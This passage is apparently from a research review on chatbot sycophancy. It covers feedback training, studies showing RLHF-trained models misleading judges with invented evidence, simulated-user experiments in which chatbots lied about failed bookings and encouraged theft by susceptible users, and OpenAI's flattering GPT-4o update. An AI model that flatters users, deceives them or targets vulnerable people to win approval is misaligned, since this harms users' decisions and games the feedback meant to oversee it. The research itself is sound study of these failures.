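| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps were small and often largest where agreement was right, such as when the user stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter.

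The small gap in the ratings does weaken the argument, but it doesn't guarantee a small effect on the chatbot. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Even a 52% preference would raise agreement in the Great Wall example from 40% to about 60% with β at 0.1. The stronger objection is that raters often preferred agreement because the user was right. Training on those ratings could still produce sycophancy if the reward model learns to favor agreement with any user, rather than only with users who are correct. The study didn't train any models on the collections, so it can't show which of these a reward model would learn.

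Raters also sometimes favoured the more agreeable reply when the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favour of that reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The largest gap came from people rating replies to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture about users' own ratings, but the collections also differ in their instructions and kinds of questions.

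Raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. This supports part of the first prediction from the political models, that pandering will be stronger when a user holds a firm opinion. The stakes for the user made no consistent difference. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's collection.

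### Flattery without human ratings

Developers can replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this avoids the problem. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked another model, Claude Opus, to write criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria plainly encouraged sycophancy. Those for supportiveness, for example, rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user's position.

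For each value, the team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with criteria that emphasised the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. But a model trained with neutral criteria agreed inappropriately on 37.9% of messages, so emphasising these values added only about two points to a rate that was already high. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some values and negative for others.

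The sixth prediction was that insulating a chatbot from users' instant reactions would weaken the distortion. This experiment adds the condition that whatever replaces those reactions must not reward agreement.

A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. The same team gave 14 models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when the profile described the person the team had written the message for. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly.

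The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. This is relevant to the fourth prediction, that the distortion will concentrate on the users who respond to it most. It shows that chatbots vary their agreement according to what they have been told about a user, which they would have to do to target anyone. But it doesn't show that the users who liked agreement most got more of it. The users were also synthetic, and real stored memories are often sparser than a tidy profile.

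### More convincing without being more correct

A chatbot can win approval by agreeing with people, but it can also do so by making a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test whether training leads chatbots to do the latter.

The researchers chose two tasks whose answers they could check. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the reading task, they trained the model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

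They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the code, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that judges accepted before training | Wrong answers that judges accepted after training |
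|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained with the reward model built for the reading task, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing between two answers.

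The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes starting with one answer and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and included more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the first test that a judge wrote.

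These results seemed to show that ordinary training teaches models to deceive people. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious faults. The software had cut the reading passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passages, so their scores could reflect how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

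Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer language model, which they had reason before answering. They gave both models the full text, and this time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human judgements or the other two experiments. The software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, so that result needs some caution too.

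According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the reward models' limited access to the text as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is reasonable, because people often rate answers about long documents they haven't read. The defence is weaker for the chatbot, which was also missing text, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let it read the passage.

The reading results are therefore poor evidence about how often normal training produces deception, but better evidence about the conditions that produce it. Training improved the argument when the reward model and the chatbot both lacked the text needed to determine the answer, and improved the answer when both had it. This fits the first prediction, that errors will be most common where the person giving the reward can't see them, and the second, that effort will move from substance to display. Similarly, when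 Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose and the model misled the judges much less often.

The repeat experiment restored the text to both models at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. In most of the original reading cases, the model had too little text to detect that its answer was wrong, so it wasn't pandering.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

Chandna and colleagues stress that their criticism concerns training on hired raters' judgements, which differ in an important way from users' own feedback. A user's messages and stored profile can reveal what kind of reply that user will reward, but a chatbot usually has no such information about a hired rater.

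Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation. In every round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and started again with the new version. They did this in four settings:

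| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encouraged the habit |
| Booking | The booking system fails, but the user can't see this | Said the booking had succeeded, or talked the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | Left out the risks |
| Politics | The user hints at an opinion | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

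These behaviours emerged within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, an invented pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the stock closely so nobody would notice. The same problems appeared when the team trained Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

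The booking setting is the clearest test of the first prediction. The user rates the conversation before learning that there is no ticket, so a lie gets a better rating than an honest report of the error. The therapy setting is weaker evidence because the researchers had told the simulated users to reward encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it.

They therefore changed the therapy setting so that only some users would reward bad advice, while the rest preferred good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This is the strongest experimental support for the fourth prediction, that the distortion will concentrate on the users who respond to it most.

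The exponential formula shows why such a small group is enough. Training changes the odds separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes any information the chatbot has about the user. Suppose encouragement earns a reward one point higher than good advice from the 2% of users who are susceptible, and one point lower from everyone else. If the prompts distinguish the two groups, training makes encouragement more common for susceptible users and rarer for the rest, and the size of each group hardly matters. If they don't, the average difference in reward is 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96, so training makes encouragement rarer for everybody.

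In the main experiment, the profiles made susceptible users easy to identify by suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then tried an arbitrary clue, in which susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour. In another version, the profiles were identical, so the chatbot could distinguish users only by how they responded during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest, so people who would never reward bad advice can still receive it when the chatbot misjudges them.

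This targeting also meets the test for pandering. When the researchers gave the same chatbot two users who differed only in character, it gave one good advice and encouraged the other. It could produce the right answer, so the bad advice didn't come from ignorance. When they asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being in the user's interest. That doesn't prove it intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its reply.

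Standard tests could miss all this. On two sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before training, and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible showed no difference. Adding safety data or filtering out harmful conversations had mixed results.

The experiment shows that training can produce such targeting, but not how common it is in real products. All the users were simulated. The booking system always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk always had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, which the paper calls unrealistic. Its argument requires only that a few real users reward harmful replies and that a chatbot can recognise them, which is plausible. But real thumbs ratings are much rarer and noisier than the simulated ones, which could make it harder for a chatbot to learn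 about a small group.

### Competing for buyers, voters and followers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models that write for an audience rather than for one user. The title refers to competitors who all act in ways that make everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

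For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. An audience of twenty people, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, read both and chose one. The researchers trained the model only on the chosen message. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

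Training worked, to a modest degree. With text feedback, the trained models beat the originals in between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests. Most kinds of harmful content also became more common:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
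| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports these changes as percentages of the starting rate, which makes them sound larger. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The increase is real, but Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. Some of the faults were also small. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had said at least 78, and one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material.

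The results also depended on the simulated audience. In the main experiment, the simulated people had short biographies. When El and Zou described them only by characteristics such as age, sex and income, training still increased populist rhetoric by an average of 19% of its starting rate and misrepresentation of products by 18%. But campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results for populism and sales are therefore more reliable than the others.

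In one check, real people compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result, so training on simulated buyers can produce descriptions that real buyers like. The check doesn't show that they preferred false claims, because misrepresentation was rare both before and after training.

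The check is relevant to the third prediction, that use can rise without benefiting users. The products were the same in both versions, so sales could rise without buyers getting anything better, although a clearer description might help some of them choose.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, so it can't confirm the fifth prediction, that competition will strengthen the distortion. El and Zou compared models before and after training, and every trained model had learned from contests. Testing the prediction would require a model trained on the same audience's reactions without a rival. Their results also don't show that more success always brings more dishonesty. After training, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often but misrepresented products more often, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation.

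The text feedback version is relevant to the second prediction, that effort will move from substance to display. Learning to predict the audience's opinions taught the models nothing new about the products or the news, but it helped them win slightly more contests on average, much as opinion polls help Maskin and Tirole's politicians.

### What is present before this training?

Models are somewhat sycophantic even before a company trains them on people's reactions. Under the exponential formula, training on rewards multiplies the probability of replies that the starting model might already give, so if a model would never agree with a mistake, no reward could make it do so. But models learn from human writing, in which people often agree with and flatter one another.

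The experiments don't show how much of this behavior comes from each stage of training. In the politics setting, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues used already agreed with users a great deal, and their training increased this. But its makers had previously tuned it to be a helpful assistant, so the high starting level may partly reflect earlier ratings. Shapira and colleagues found that a model endorsed some users' mistakes before reinforcement learning and more afterwards.

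With no profile of the user, the 14 finished chatbots that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with between 0.2% and 48% of the same messages, depending on the model. The study doesn't explain the differences, but the range shows that a chatbot built for the public doesn't have to be highly sycophantic.

The starting level of agreement also affects how much damage biased ratings can do. In the Great Wall example, training raised agreement from 40% to 83%. If the model had started at 1%, the same raters and β would have raised agreement to 7%. A model that is confident of the facts starts with much less flattery for training to amplify.

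## How much do chatbots flatter, and what does it do to people?

Flattery is easiest to measure when a question has a known answer. If a user insists that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees, anyone can see the mistake. But when someone asks whether it was fair not to invite their sister to a party, there is no known answer to compare the reply with. The political models predict the most pandering in cases like this, because users can't check the advice before they react to it.

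Many people now ask chatbots for such advice. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, cites a government survey of 1,019 South Koreans who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had followed its advice in making a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner.

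### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues had no set of correct answers to score chatbots against, so they compared the chatbots with people. Their study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, was published in Science in March 2026 and covered 11 models. These included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and models from Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek.

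The researchers looked at whether a reply approved of something the user had done or planned to do. A language model labelled the replies, and the team calculated:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

They used three collections of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
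| Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's best-known result is that AI endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is a difference in percentage points, which the main text gives as 48 for the advice questions. The models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the figure as 50% in an earlier version with the same title, and reported two experiments with 1,604 people, so older news stories have different numbers.

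One of the Reddit writers had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, GPT-4o blamed the park and called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The models differed widely on these posts. Gemini sided with the writer in 18% of cases and Qwen in 79%. But on the advice questions, even the least agreeable model's rate was 38 percentage points above the human rate.

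The endorsement rate leaves out the many replies that took no clear position. The team could count a median of 885 replies to the advice questions and 1,432 to the harmful statements, or 29% and 22% of the prompts. A model that endorsed 87% of the actions it judged might therefore have endorsed only a quarter of all the actions users asked about. The gap between models and people is still large, but it doesn't mean that chatbots approve of nearly everything.

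### Are Reddit users a fair standard?

The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The human rate is 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the verdict went against the writer. That rate reflects the crowd's verdict, and some individual readers presumably disagreed. People who enjoy judging strangers online may also be harsher than most. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used paid online workers as the standard instead.

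Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a broader objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter that Science published in July 2026. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they often flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, so fewer people would adopt it. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes much of the exchange.

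In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, sometimes all at once. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict as the comparison because many users see AI as neutral and objective. They wrote that it is an open question whether chatbots also side with users more than friends and relatives would.

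Both sides have a point. Most people would expect a friend to be kinder than a stranger on Reddit, but a friend also has to live with the results of bad advice. The dispute affects how much of the models' agreement counts as excessive, but not the experiments described below, which compared one chatbot with another.

### Flattery that never says "you were right"

A chatbot can take the user's side without approving of anything. If someone asks for help wording an angry message to a colleague, a chatbot that polishes the message has accepted that sending it is a good idea. The ELEPHANT benchmark, one of the tests that Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, review, looks for several ways in which a reply can protect the user's self-image. On open advice questions, it found large differences between 11 models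 and people:

| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

These measures capture things that the endorsement rate misses, such as vague advice and unquestioned assumptions, but they are also looser. Validation includes comforting the user, which is often right, and some problems have no single answer that an adviser should push. So the 72% is not a rate of sycophancy as the term is usually defined. The framing result is perhaps the most worrying for users, because someone who has misunderstood their own problem needs an adviser to question how they describe it. People did worst on this measure, and they too accepted the framing more often than not.

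### Newer models and repeated pressure

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer reports focus more on how chatbots respond when a user keeps insisting. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation with each of seven models. The most resistant model affirmed the statement in 0.08% of its responses, and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models accepted the falsehood, rejected it and then accepted it again.

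Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough pushing can get a chatbot to repeat even the claim that the Earth is flat. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) quotes one of them, Tianyu Jiang, as saying, "You push a few turns and the models change." The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes to reduce sycophancy since the study.

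Low rates of agreement with obvious falsehoods don't show that a chatbot gives honest advice. There is conclusive evidence that the Earth is round, but a chatbot advising on a quarrel usually has only the user's account.

Repeated feedback is especially important for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and often get comments along the way. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested a simple version of this. Six models each judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. Jittham then asked the models "Are you sure?", told them they were wrong, or had them list reasons for and against before answering again.

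When Jittham asked the models only whether they were sure, they changed between 4% and 11% of their answers. When he told them they were wrong, they changed about 25%, abandoning a correct answer in 19% of cases and correcting a mistake in 6%. Average accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 60.4% when Jittham asked each question once. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

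These figures aren't quite consistent, because with only two possible answers, that many changes should have cut accuracy by 13 points instead of six. The models' first answers may have been better in the runs with pressure, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Fake hotel reviews are also very hard to recognise, so there is good reason to reconsider an uncertain answer.

The abstract's claim that more capable models are more susceptible has little support. Models that reason before answering drifted by almost the same amount as models that don't. The test also didn't involve planning or tools, and its models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. It didn't measure today's agents, but its results are a reason to test them for this fault.

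### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to see how flattery affects people. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever results looked best. The 2,405 participants lived in the United States, and their average age was 38.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

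In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. For half of them, the chatbot took their side. It endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the level of flattery was realistic.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
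| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Change in feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Change in willingness to make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The changes are differences between people who got the flattering reply and those who got the critical one. They were smallest for real conflicts, which are the most relevant case. On the seven-point scale, the flattered group scored about 5.2 for feeling in the right, compared with 4.2 for the other group, and about 4.5 for willingness to make amends, compared with 5. So most people who had talked to the flattering chatbot were not refusing to apologise. Still, half a point is a noticeable difference after one short conversation about a real conflict.

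In the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattering group. This may be because flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Both analyses were exploratory, so they deserve less confidence than the main results.

Despite these effects, people rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher and put more trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity. They were also 13% more willing to come back with similar questions.

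This is the most direct support so far for the prediction that use can rise without benefiting users. The replies that made people more sure of themselves, in conflicts where outsiders had blamed them, also earned higher ratings. A company that compared the two chatbots by thumbs-up votes would probably have released the flattering one. Raters' preference for it was modest, but training can turn even a slight preference into a large change in a chatbot's behaviour.

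### What the experiments leave open

Every participant got either approval or disapproval. Without a group that got a neutral reply or no reply, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral option was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that politely avoids taking sides may therefore have some of the same effect as one that agrees.

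Apologising also isn't always good. Reddit readers had agreed that the writer was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged the real ones. The researchers had asked for conflicts similar to their examples, but some participants must have been in the right, and the approving chatbot may have given them the better advice. The third experiment shows that a chatbot can influence how people see their own quarrels, but not how often that influence was harmful.

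All the main measures are of intentions. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to their sister or colleague, or whether they used the chatbot again. People often don't do what they say they will, so someone who felt vindicated by the flattering chat might still have apologised the next morning, and someone who resolved to apologise after the critical one might never have done it.

The ratings of real Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* support at least the finding about approval. The South Korean survey suggests people act on chatbots' advice, although its questions didn't cover whether the chatbots had simply agreed with them.

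The experiments also covered only one session. Over months, people might learn to discount a chatbot that always agrees, or they might come to rely on it and stop asking anyone else. Eight turns are too few to show either outcome. The evidence on heavy use raises separate questions about dependence and loneliness.

### Warmth and endorsement

The first experiment tested the effect of tone by giving the same verdicts in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply approved of their actions. A chatbot can therefore tell someone kindly that they behaved badly without losing the benefit of the criticism.

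In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person trusted the writer more and rated the advice more highly, but flattery influenced both groups about equally. Labeling a chatbot as an AI is therefore unlikely to protect users from flattery.

People who thought the adviser was objective were more easily swayed. This is only a correlation, since the researchers measured that belief and didn't assign it. It matters because endorsement often sounds objective, and a reply in measured, analytical language can approve of almost anything without seeming to flatter. Stanford University (2026), where several of the researchers work, reports that participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, and that some described the flattering one as "fair" or "honest".

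Warmth may still cause problems in practice. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in which warmer chatbots were more likely to validate users' false beliefs, particularly when users revealed that they were vulnerable. This doesn't contradict the result on tone, because Cheng and colleagues changed only the style and kept the verdict the same, whereas a company that adjusts its chatbot's personality can change both. The company would have to check whether a friendlier version had also become more agreeable.

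### What happens when a chatbot disagrees?

Braden Hall and William Hart compared a chatbot that agreed with users, one that challenged them, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. According to Lee, they asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of the three, and published the study in Computers in Human Behavior in October 2026.

People liked the agreeing chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the agreeing one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort.

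The last result is the most useful because it adds the comparison missing from the experiments in Science. People can experience the effects of a flattering chatbot without asking for one. But similar effects don't prove that the ordinary chatbot flattered people just as much. It may have disagreed at times, but too gently to make anyone think harder.

The other measures also have limits. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more to a chatbot that challenges them because they are defending themselves. Hall and Hart didn't find out whether anyone made a better decision about their relationship. Someone who has just been through a breakup may also want company more than an argument, and the agreeing chatbot could be the right one for that.

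PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three separate experiments, which looked at politics rather than relationships. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned them or one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with other political issues. According to the article, chatbots that validated people's views made them more likely to think of themselves as better than average. This effect goes beyond the topic of the conversation, since a chatbot's agreement about gun laws gives people no new evidence about their own abilities.

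### People who notice the flattery

Users' complaints about chatbot flattery suggest that not everyone prefers it. Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for discussions of flattery between July and December 2025. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people, then read a selection closely.

Some users were irritated that nearly every answer opened with praise and just wanted the chatbot to get to the point. Others had more serious complaints. One who had relied on ChatGPT for a start-up found that it approved of even the business ideas they had made bad on purpose. Another had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation after realising how little the praise meant.

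Users had worked out several ways to detect flattery. They gave the chatbot weak work to see if it would object, put the same question to a rival chatbot, or repeated the question with the opposite slant. One pretended to be somebody else. These are informal versions of the tests that researchers use, so a determined user can probably learn a good deal about a chatbot's honesty. But few people are likely to run such tests during a painful quarrel, when they most need to know whether the chatbot is flattering them.

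Many users were grateful for the chatbot's support. Some who had been through trauma, or had nobody else to talk to, said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concerns. These are rough counts based on word lists. They also come from people who chose to discuss the subject on a forum, so they don't measure how common either opinion is among users in general.

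The positive comments also cover both flattery and justified support. A chatbot that tells an abused woman she is right to be afraid isn't flattering her, because she is right. Users who credited ChatGPT with helping them may have valued its warmth, its accuracy or its agreement, and a forum post rarely gives enough detail to tell which.

The complaints seem to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people preferred the flattering chatbot. One explanation is that people dislike flattery when they notice it, and it is much harder to notice that a calm, balanced-sounding reply never considered the other person's side than that a chatbot calls every question brilliant. If this is right, a company that responds to complaints could remove the gushing openings but leave the chatbot endorsing the user's side, so users would be less annoyed but just as misled.

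Some people who noticed the flattery stopped asking ChatGPT about personal matters, and some moved to a competitor. One user switched to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. This complicates the prediction that competition will make the distortion stronger, because companies can also lose customers by flattering them, though only if the customers recognise the flattery.

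## What happened when companies tuned chatbots to users' votes?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had preferred in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it was excessively flattering. OpenAI admitted the main facts in two public accounts. Most other details are less certain because they come from journalists' interviews with employees, some of them anonymous.

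### How votes trained GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and by the following spring it was ChatGPT's default model. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that a shift towards users' one-click feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. People involved in the training called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to passages of the article on the website ziyunli. OpenAI's own accounts mention training on thumbs ratings but not this method.

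Each vote came from the person who had asked the question, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse.

Before GPT-4o's release, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did little better on its internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet the number of people using ChatGPT each day rose by what one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". This only loosely fits the prediction that use can rise without benefiting users. Science tests don't measure whether explanations are clearer or the tone is more fitting, and the account comes from a few insiders who spoke to reporters.

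Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users.

OpenAI was also paying more attention to how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023. He said some colleagues objected because they were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

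### The version that won the test

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

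The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing because they were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never formally objected. In either case, managers had a warning from people whose job was to judge the chatbot's manner, and they gave more weight to the A/B test.

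Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case. ChatGPT told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." People post the worst replies, and some users were deliberately baiting the chatbot, so these examples aren't a fair sample. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern and said the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which are more dangerous than compliments.

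On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI hasn't published the A/B test's results, so any explanation of why participants liked a chatbot that the public mocked is partly a guess. Most users may have mildly preferred HH while a vocal minority hated it, in which case an average would show only the preference. Flattery is also hard to recognise in a single conversation. Someone ChatGPT calls a genius may think they deserve the praise until they see it say the same to other people, as users did once they posted their conversations on X and Reddit.

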